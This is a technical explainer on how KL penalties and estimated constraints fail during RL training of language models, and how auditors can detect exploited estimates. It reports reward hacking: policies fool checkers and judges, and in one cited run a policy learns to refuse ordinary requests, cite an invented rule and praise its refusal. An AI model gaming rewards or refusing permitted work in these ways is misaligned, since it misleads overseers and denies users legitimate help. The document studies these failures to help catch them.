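The engineer can also use the optimizer's violations to train the model. In *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025) study problems in which a model predicts unknown numbers in a constraint, such as the weights of items to pack. During training, their program predicts the weights, solves the packing problem and checks the solution against the true weights. If the load is too heavy, it adjusts the model so that the predicted constraint would rule out that solution. A second term in the training objective keeps the solution that is best under the true weights allowed, since the model could otherwise predict weights so high that the optimizer packs nothing.

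When Mandi and colleagues put 80% of the training weight on avoiding violations, the share of infeasible solutions on three problems was 6%, 4% and 18%, compared with 33%, 60% and 53% when they trained only for accurate predictions. However, the feasible solutions were further from the best possible ones. The method does not guarantee any particular violation rate on new problems, but Thind and colleagues note that their calibration can also be applied to a model trained to produce good decisions.

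## Would computing the penalty exactly solve the problem?

Computing the KL penalty exactly would stop a policy from exploiting errors in the penalty, but the policy could still exploit errors in the reward. The penalty limits how far a policy drifts from the reference policy, and some bad behavior requires very little drift.

In both failures, the logged KL divergence stays within its limit while the policy's answers get worse. The logged figure may be too low, as in the example with a forced minimum length, or it may be correct and the limit allows the bad answers. More accurate measurement would fix the problem only in the first case.

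### A huge mistaken reward for almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the measured reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. They show what can happen when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially. For any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy then reaches the target within the limit. If the true value is not also heavy-tailed, such a policy can be almost no better than the reference policy.

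Suppose the reference policy writes a certain nonsense text once in a trillion answers, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. All other answers have an average reward of zero. A trained policy writes the nonsense text once in 1,000 answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward is 10. If $q$ is the text's probability under the reference policy and $\alpha$ its probability under the trained policy, the exact KL divergence is

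$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{q}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-q}$$

or about 0.02. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy pays a penalty of 0.002 for a gain of 10, although 999 of every 1,000 answers are no better than before.

The next table adds a more common text with a smaller reward and a rarer one with a larger reward. The average reward is 10 in every row.

| Mistaken reward | Probability under reference | Probability under trained policy | KL divergence |
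|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 |

From one row to the next, the policy has to produce the text only a hundredth as often. The text also becomes a million times rarer under the reference policy, but that rarity affects the KL divergence only through its logarithm. If the text's probability under the reference policy instead fell as $e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the reward, every row would have a KL divergence of about 10.

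The effect of such an error on training depends on whether the safeguard is a strict limit on the divergence or a penalty with a fixed weight. Under a strict limit, the policy writes the text only rarely. With a fixed weight, the policy could write the text every time. This would raise the divergence to 27.6, but at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be only 2.8, compared with a reward of 10,000. The best policy would write the text less than half the time only if the weight exceeded about 360.

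### Are real reward errors like this?

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They measured the rewards for random sequences of tokens and for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Writing the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. However, the researchers measured rewards rather than errors, and a stronger search might find worse cases.

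They also prove a result in favor of the KL penalty. If the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit. But real errors are probably not independent of true value. For example, a reward model might score very good and very bad answers accurately but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre answers, even if the errors are normally distributed and average zero.

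Many training programs use a bounded reward, such as 1 for an answer that a checking program accepts and 0 otherwise. Such a reward rules out the extreme case, but the penalty can still fail in less severe ways.

### The best policy under an exact penalty

The policy that maximises reward minus an exact KL penalty has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

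Training multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the output's measured reward. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, the measured reward alone determines which one the trained policy prefers. With $\beta=0.1$, if the measured reward wrongly favors the worse of two such images by 0.2, the trained policy is 7.4 times as likely to produce it as the better one.

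With a reward of 1 or 0, correct answers and wrongly accepted ones get the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a wrongly accepted answer 10% of the time and a rejected answer 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$ the factor is 7.4, and the best policy gives these answers 62%, 21% and 17% of the time. Wrongly accepted answers become about twice as common, even with an exact penalty and perfect optimization. But they still make up a quarter of accepted answers, as they did before training.

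### What happened in experiments

The earliest detailed measurements come from OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized against the smaller models. The true score, meaning the large model's score, first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

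$$d\,(a-b\,d)\ \text{ for best-of-}N,\qquad d\,(a-b\log d)\ \text{ for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the small reward model. For example, with $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the true score under best-of-*N* sampling peaks at a divergence of 6.25 and is back at its starting level at 25.

In the best-of-*N* experiments, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence with a formula, $\log N-(N-1)/N$, instead of estimating it from text. An error in a sampled KL estimate therefore can't explain why the true score fell.

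In the reinforcement learning runs, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score at any given divergence. It only made training settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping early would. The penalty also raised the small model's score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

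The divergence at which harm begins also depends on the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, fitted a law that predicts true performance from the KL limit and the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. Knowing the exact divergence is therefore not enough to tell whether a policy is still in the safe range.

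In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, using KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They checked the results with a much larger judge. At every weight, they saw similar reward hacking, in which the training judge's score rises while the larger judge's score falls.

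This sweep does not show that an exact penalty would also have failed. The program estimated the penalty from text sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which distorts the estimate unless the penalty uses the same temperature. The larger judge was also an imperfect measure of quality. In other runs, a policy learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and praise its own refusal, and the larger judge gave these answers high scores.

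The KL penalty did help in the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models on GSM8K mathematics problems, and either a small language model or a fixed rule checked the answers. The table shows true accuracy after training. The last column shows results for an alternative penalty, described below.

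| Model size and checker | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, language model | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion, language model | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5 billion, rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model learned to fool the language-model checker, and its accuracy fell far below its original 37.5%. Adding the penalty prevented this. With the more reliable rule, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's accuracy.

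These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that works like early stopping can greatly improve the final model if training would otherwise continue long past the peak. Showing that the penalty does more than this would require comparing policies at the same divergence.

### A limit on distance but not direction

An exact KL divergence guarantees a limit on how much the probability of a wrongly accepted answer can change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives this limit from Pinsker's inequality. At a divergence of $K$, the probability can differ from its value under the reference policy by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, which is 10 percentage points when $K$ is 0.02. If 0.02 is only an estimate and the true divergence is 2, the inequality guarantees nothing.

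The weights used in practice are too small to ensure such a low divergence. Moya and colleagues show that, for idealised training that starts at the reference policy, the divergence can't exceed $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the share of answers accepted at the start and $\beta$ is the weight. If $p_0$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is 4. Pinsker's inequality then limits the change in a probability to 1.41, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1. $\beta$ would have to be 20 to guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points.

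Even a tight limit doesn't determine whether the policy moves towards correct or incorrect answers. Moya and colleagues prove this by supposing that the correct answers and the wrongly accepted ones trade places. The checker would still accept the same answers, so the rewards, the penalty and the training run would be identical. But an update that reduced errors before the swap would now reduce correct answers. Therefore no penalty that uses only the policy, a reference policy and the checker can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

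The missing information must come from another source, such as checks of whether accepted answers are correct. In one experiment, a model had to replace digits according to given rules, but the checking program looked only at the last two digits. Ordinary training ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. Training that also used correctness checks on a random quarter of accepted answers ended with 95.2% correct.

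Pulling a policy back towards the reference can increase errors if training has already made the policy better than the reference. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, observed this in a model small enough for them to compute the probability of every answer exactly. The model answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer.

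Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training without a penalty reduced that share to about 2.5%. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the penalty restoring the original mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts. But a strong penalty also keeps rejected answers common. If the reference policy solves a problem only 1% of the time, the formula for the best policy gives a success rate of about 22% at $\beta=0.3$, even if the checker accepts no wrong answers. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to every problem, training at a higher learning rate greatly increased the share of wrong answers, so a pull towards the reference policy should help in that case.

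### Penalties on other quantities

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL to rare outputs that become more common. It is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

For the nonsense text with a reward of 10,000, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, while the KL divergence is 0.02. The chi-squared divergence also rises from row to row in the table above instead of falling.

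Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee from this divergence. They assume that measured and true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the reference policy. Let $\Delta\widehat R$ and $\Delta R$ be the gains in measured and true reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta R\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta\widehat R-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

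The square root is the most that the part of measured reward unrelated to true reward can have contributed to the measured gain. With a correlation of 0.8, a measured gain of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound is consistent with the result of Moya and colleagues because it uses the correlation, which is extra information about true reward.

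Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the two policies reach each combination of situation and action, not only which actions they choose, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. They tested the penalty on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, and on RLHF. It improved true reward in all four, often by more than a KL penalty did, and its results depended less on the penalty's weight.

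However, they estimate the divergence with a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behavior apart. If the network's estimate is 1 when the true value is 4, the calculated gain of 0.5 may not exist. Changing the penalty can therefore bring back the measurement problem.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes another family, the Rényi divergences. The best policy then multiplies the reference probabilities by a power of the reward, cut off at a threshold, instead of by an exponential of the reward, which limits the influence of a single very large reward.

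Gradient regularization, the method of Ackermann and colleagues, penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient rather than distance from a reference policy. This steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The method is based on the idea that mistaken rewards often form narrow peaks, as when a particular pattern of brackets leads a judge to give too high a score. In the GSM8K runs with a language-model checker, the gradient grew as reward hacking began.

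The method beat the KL penalty in all four rows of the table above, and in a test on general instructions with three model sizes. But the proof assumes continuous actions, which text does not have, and Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken reward could also form a broad plateau. For example, if a checker accepts every answer, the gradient and the penalty are both zero, no matter how many answers are wrong.

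### Attributing a failure

Developers can find out which failure has occurred by reproducing it in a model small enough for them to compute the penalty exactly. The multiplication model of Li and colleagues is a good template. The developers would train it once with the estimate from the large system and once with the exact penalty and its exact gradient, keeping everything else the same, including the starting weights, the reward, $\beta$ and the number of steps. They can also calculate the best policy directly from the formula, without training.

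Suppose wrongly accepted answers make up 10% of the reference policy's answers, and the three calculations give these results.

| Policy | Wrongly accepted answers |
|---|---|
| Best policy from the formula | 21% |
| Trained with the exact penalty | 26% |
| Trained with the estimated penalty | 40% |

The objective accounts for 11 percentage points of the increase, which better measurement would not remove. Imperfect training adds 5 points. The remaining 14 come from the estimate, whose value or gradient is wrong. An estimated penalty may also be weaker than the exact one, so the developers should repeat the comparison at several values of $\beta$ and compare runs that end at the same exactly computed divergence.

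One pair of runs is not enough. Li and colleagues did ten runs with different random seeds, using a checker that accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. By the end, the share of accepted answers that were wrong ranged from 2% to 56% across the runs. A small model may also be unable to learn the behavior that caused the large model's failure. Li and colleagues had to put the wrong answers into their model's early training data, and its answers are only two tokens long. If the small model doesn't fail even with the estimated penalty, the test can't show what caused the failure in the large one.

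## How can one audit a system for exploited estimates?

An auditor can check whether training has exploited an estimated penalty or constraint by measuring the true quantity at the final policy with a method that was never used in training. If the estimate is too low there, and the error is much larger than at similar policies that training did not select, exploitation is the likely cause. The best way to measure the true quantity depends on the penalty or constraint.

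### The procedure

1. State the true quantity. The limit applies to a particular policy, with particular sampling settings, inputs and units. Without these, the auditor may compare two numbers that were never supposed to agree.
2. Measure that quantity at the final policy, with fresh samples and a different estimator. The old samples contain the lucky errors that training favoured, and the old estimator would repeat its persistent errors.
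3. Repeat the measurement at saved earlier versions of the policy and plot the estimate gap over training. A gap that was there from the start needs no selection to explain it.
4. Measure the gap at control policies that training did not select but that have the same estimated penalty and a similar reward. This separates exploitation from an estimate that is poor for every policy of that kind.
5. Vary the optimization pressure, for example by training for longer or choosing among more candidates, and see whether the gap follows. For a KL penalty, raising $\beta$ is a less useful test, because it rewards a low estimate more but also holds the policy closer to the reference.
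6. Check the gradient separately. An accurate estimate can still come with a training step that enforces a different penalty.

If the auditor chooses controls by screening thousands of random policies for a low estimated penalty, she selects for underestimates herself, and the controls will have large gaps too. It is safer to take a few random changes to the starting policy and scale each one until its estimated penalty matches.

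An audit's result can change completely depending on which true quantity the estimate is compared with. In the earlier example with a forced minimum length, the k1 estimate for the first 20 tokens was −76, which is far enough below zero to be a Hugging Face warning sign. It can be compared with three correct values, each measuring something different. The exact next-token divergences at those 20 positions add up to 43. If the model writes freely, it usually stops at once, and the true KL divergence is about 2.2. If users will always run it with the minimum length, the forced part of the text hasn't changed, so its divergence is zero.

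### Exact sums over the next token

The best general tool for the KL penalty comes from Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The policy writes $M$ texts. At every position in each text, the program compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens, not only for the token that the policy picked:

$$\widehat D=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n}\sum_{a}\pi\big(a\mid y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)\,\log\frac{\pi\big(a\mid y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(a\mid y^{(m)}_{<n}\big)}$$

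Here $a$ runs over the vocabulary and $y^{(m)}_{<n}$ is the part of text $m$ before position $n$. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization, which means replacing a random value with its average given what is already known. The estimate is correct on average, can't be negative and never has a higher variance than k1. It is exact when the text is a single token, so for the policy that gave A probability 0.999 and B probability 0.001, it returns 0.69 every time, while k3 gave 0.19 in most batches.

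Amini and colleagues tested the new estimate on GPT-2, a small model, tuned to write positive film reviews. With one text per prompt, k1 and the new estimate both averaged 6.76, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11, so the new estimate needs about half as many texts for the same precision. k3, applied to whole texts, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute its low average to numerical instability and its spread to rare texts to which the reference policy assigns much higher probability than the tuned model does.

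The method needs no extra runs of the network, because a language model already computes all the next-token probabilities to pick a token. If handling the whole vocabulary at every position is still impractical, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes a lighter version called Top-k KL. It sums exactly over some of the tokens and samples one of the rest, weighted so that both the value and the gradient are correct on average.

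The texts still have to be sampled from the policy under audit, without restrictions. The same program should generate the texts and compute their probabilities, since *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that generating text with one numerical routine and scoring it with another biases the gradient. The result also depends partly on chance, because the sum includes a rare first token even if it is never sampled, but leaves out the text that would have followed it.

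### Testing the gradient

In a small enough model, the auditor can compare the estimated gradient with the exact one. Shah and colleagues did this with sequences of zeros and ones in which the probability of a one depends on how many ones came before. The KL divergence and its gradient have exact formulas in this model. In 200 trials with 1,000 sequences each, only k1 in the reward gave a gradient close to the true one. With k1 in the loss, the gradient varied relatively little between trials but was badly biased, so low variance doesn't show that a gradient is correct.

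The test sequences need at least two tokens. As Yao and colleagues point out, a penalty in the loss leaves out each token's effect on later text, and a single-token test can't reveal that omission. Exact sums over the next token have the same weakness if the software simply differentiates them. Amini and colleagues give a separate gradient formula that includes the effect of earlier tokens.

For a full-size model, the auditor can start from a policy that has already drifted, turn off the reward and train on the penalty alone. The KL divergence, measured with exact next-token sums, should fall.

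Developers can make such checks easier by recording, for every run, which estimator they used and whether they put it in the loss or the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from practice, recommends this because a KL term in the loss can have little effect even at a reasonable $\beta$. It also recommends recording how the program averages the loss over tokens, since the same recipe gives different results in different libraries. Its advice to move the penalty from the loss to the reward suits k1 but would be risky with k3.

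### Tighter likelihoods for diffusion models

For a masked diffusion language model, the auditor also has to state how the model chooses which blanks to fill. If it follows a fixed rule, such as always filling the blank it is most confident about, she can compute a text's exact likelihood. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) replays the text's generation, filling in its actual tokens instead of sampling, and adds up their log-probabilities. This takes one network run per step. The auditor would replay each text once with the policy and once with the reference policy, which may fill the blanks in a different order.

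If the model fills blanks in random order, she can use a multi-sample bound, which averages the probabilities of $K$ random routes before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{\sigma_k}(x)\Big]$$

Here $p_{\sigma_k}(x)$ is the probability of writing text $x$ in the order $\sigma_k$. With $K=1$ the bound is the ELBO. *Esoteric Language Models* (Sahoo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the bound gets tighter as $K$ grows and converges to the true log-likelihood. In the earlier example with routes of probability 0.4 and 0.1, the slack falls from 0.22 with one order to 0.11 with two and 0.02 with ten.

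Sahoo and colleagues applied the bound to MDLM, a standard masked diffusion model, on texts of 128 tokens. They report a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 31.78 using the ELBO and 26.82 using the bound with 1,000 orders. The ELBO was therefore too low by at least 0.17 per token, or about 22 for a whole text. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* describes the ELBO as tight, which is hard to reconcile with this gap, though the gap was measured on only one model and dataset.

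A slack of 22 cancels out of the KL estimate if the reference policy has the same slack on the same texts. So the auditor compares the difference between the two models' ELBOs with the difference between their multi-sample bounds. If the ELBOs differ by 3 on average and the tighter bounds by 8, the penalty was probably about 5 too low. A difference between two lower bounds can be wrong in either direction, so she should raise $K$ until the difference stops changing. The upper bound that Wang and colleagues derived for SPG could limit the error from the other side if she restores the constant that their training program leaves out.

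Checking one 128-token text with 1,000 orders takes 128,000 runs of the network. A model that fills many blanks at once needs far fewer runs. For example, a model that writes a block of text in four steps needs 301 runs for 100 orders, according to the formula in *Train the Sampler You Run* (2026). However, that paper uses the bound as a training objective, and a model trained this way needs another check.

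The tighter bound is unsuitable if the real system does not fill blanks in random order. Turok and colleagues obtained an exact perplexity of 29.03 on the same dataset when MDLM filled the blanks with the most confident predictions first, within small blocks. This is lower than the ELBO's figure but higher than the figure for random order.

### Complete episodes for cost critics

One can audit a cost critic by running the policy to the end of each test episode and comparing the critic's predictions with the total actual cost, discounted in the same way. Gao and colleagues did this throughout training and plotted the estimate minus the true cost, so underestimates appear below zero.

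A small average gap can be misleading. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) measured the true cost minus the predicted cost on states that simulated robots visited, and the average was only 0.001 to 0.004 per time step. But the cost was based on speed, which changes smoothly and is easy to predict. The measurement does not cover the paper's other tasks, which are battles where the cost is the rare and irreversible loss of a unit. If one episode in 1,000 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the average cost is 1 per episode, but a test of 400 episodes has a 67% chance of finding no cost.

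### Held-out records

When nobody can run new trials, the auditor can set aside some records before training and use them to estimate the final policy's cost. This method, called off-policy evaluation, gives much weaker evidence than new trials. Reweighting the records to match the new policy breaks down over many steps, as in the earlier example where only one record in a million matched. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses the alternatives of fitting a new critic for the final policy or learning a model of the environment. These avoid the extreme weights, but they have their own settings, such as network size, and the auditor has no true values to use in choosing them.

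Liu and colleagues propose choosing among candidate critics by checking how consistent each is with the recorded rewards and transitions. Their guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is correct. It is also useless when the records hardly cover what the policy would do, as happens with a policy that has exploited errors on unseen actions. According to *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), existing methods also have no principled way to tell whether the data are sufficient. When coverage is in doubt, the auditor can only report that she can't clear the policy.

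The training critic cannot replace held-out records in an audit. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops, ranks policies trained with different settings by the average value their own critics assign them. The researchers could then test each policy in 100 simulated episodes. Without a simulator, such a ranking could favour the policies whose critics have the largest errors.

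### An example audit

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse robot is allowed an average cost of at most 25 per episode, and its critic predicts 24 for the final policy. An auditor runs the policy for 400 new complete episodes and measures an average cost of 36, with a standard deviation of 40 between episodes. The standard error is therefore 2, and the gap between the measured and predicted costs is 12, give or take 4 (two standard errors). The auditor repeats this for three earlier versions of the policy.

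| Training steps | Predicted cost | Measured cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 24 | 36 | 12 |

In the second half of training, the predicted cost stayed within the limit while the true cost rose. That could simply mean the critic is inaccurate for every policy unlike the starting one. To check, the auditor makes 20 control policies by randomly changing the starting policy until the critic predicts a cost of 24, while keeping their rewards close to the final policy's. The gap between true and predicted cost averages 2 across the controls and ranges from −2 to 6, about as much spread as measurement error alone would produce.

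She then trains new policies with the Lagrange multiplier fixed at 0, 1 and 4, using several random seeds for each. The average gaps are 2, 6 and 13, so the gap grows with the pressure to lower the predicted cost. Finally, she changes the policy's parameters slightly and confirms that the critic's prediction changes by the amount the program's gradient implies, which rules out a mistake in the code. Selection probably accounts for about 10 of the 12 points in the final gap. The robot's true cost is 44% over its limit.

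### When an audit finds no violations

When a limit concerns a rare event, such as a serious injury, a test may contain no violations even though the true rate is above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A test without violations therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below roughly $3/n$. After 1,000 harmless answers, up to 0.3% of answers could still be harmful. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a violation.

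The rule is well known in medicine, where researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge notices only half of all harmful answers, the upper limit doubles to $6/n$. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, with $n$ as the size of the subgroup. If only 100 of 3,000 test prompts are in Spanish and no harmful answers are found, the rate of harmful answers in Spanish could still be 3%. The trials must also be independent, because a thousand answers to the same ten prompts provide little evidence about other prompts.

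### When developers reuse the audit

If developers audit many policies and release the one with the best result, the audit becomes part of the optimization, and its results are subject to the optimizer's curse. If 50 versions of the invented robot all have a true cost of 36, the lowest measured cost will average about 31.5.

Held-out records are harder to replace, and even careful analysts can overfit to them. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated data with 10,000 random attributes and random binary labels, so no method could be expected to predict the labels more than 50% of the time. Among the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and held-out data, an analyst picked the 500 most strongly correlated in the training data. The resulting predictor was right 63% of the time on the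 held-out data and 50% of the time on fresh data. The analyst had used the held-out data to choose the attributes, so it was no longer a fair test of the predictor.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that limits how much each check reveals about the held-out data. It compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If not, she gets the held-out result with some noise added, and the disagreement counts toward a fixed limit. She can run a huge number of checks as long as few of them reveal a disagreement. The limit on disagreements grows with the square of the size of the held-out set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) calls this limit a weakness and proposes a method that works for a wider range of hypotheses.

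A safety audit often needs only a simpler budget, in which the auditor answers just "pass" or "fail" and the developers stop at the first pass. After a failure, they know only that they must try again. If each test has at most a 0.5% chance of passing a bad policy, ten attempts together have at most a 5% chance of passing one. If the auditor instead reveals ten separate yes-or-no answers, each of the 1,024 possible patterns of answers could lead the developers to a different policy, and the guarantee becomes up to 1,024 times weaker.

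Developers who want detailed results can get them from a separate set of test episodes. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each method a fixed number of test episodes for choosing its settings and reports performance for different numbers of episodes. Under the same approach, an auditor would count those episodes as part of training and keep others for a single final audit. The certificate for returned decisions and the Seldonian safety test also depend on data that was not used to make the choice.

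### Errors the checker shares

Fresh samples do not help if the checker has a persistent error of its own. An auditor never sees the true gap directly. What she measures is

$$\text{measured gap}=\text{true gap}-\text{checker's own gap}$$

where the checker's own gap is the true cost minus the checker's figure. Suppose the robot's test episodes run in a simulator that misses the same light collisions that were missing from the critic's training data. The critic predicts 24, the simulator gives 26, and the true cost is 36. The measured gap is 2, although the true gap is 12. It would stay small throughout training and at any optimization pressure, so no step of the procedure would reveal the problem.

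Shared errors are common enough to matter. Llama-Guard-3 missed half of the harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and in simulations by Bastani and colleagues, models retrained on resampled data could repeat the original model's false gain. Using a different network or random seed therefore makes a checker only weakly independent. A checker is more useful if it fails for different reasons, as a physical collision sensor does when checking a simulator. The auditor can also plant known violations and count how many the checker finds, though these may be easier to spot than violations favoured by training.
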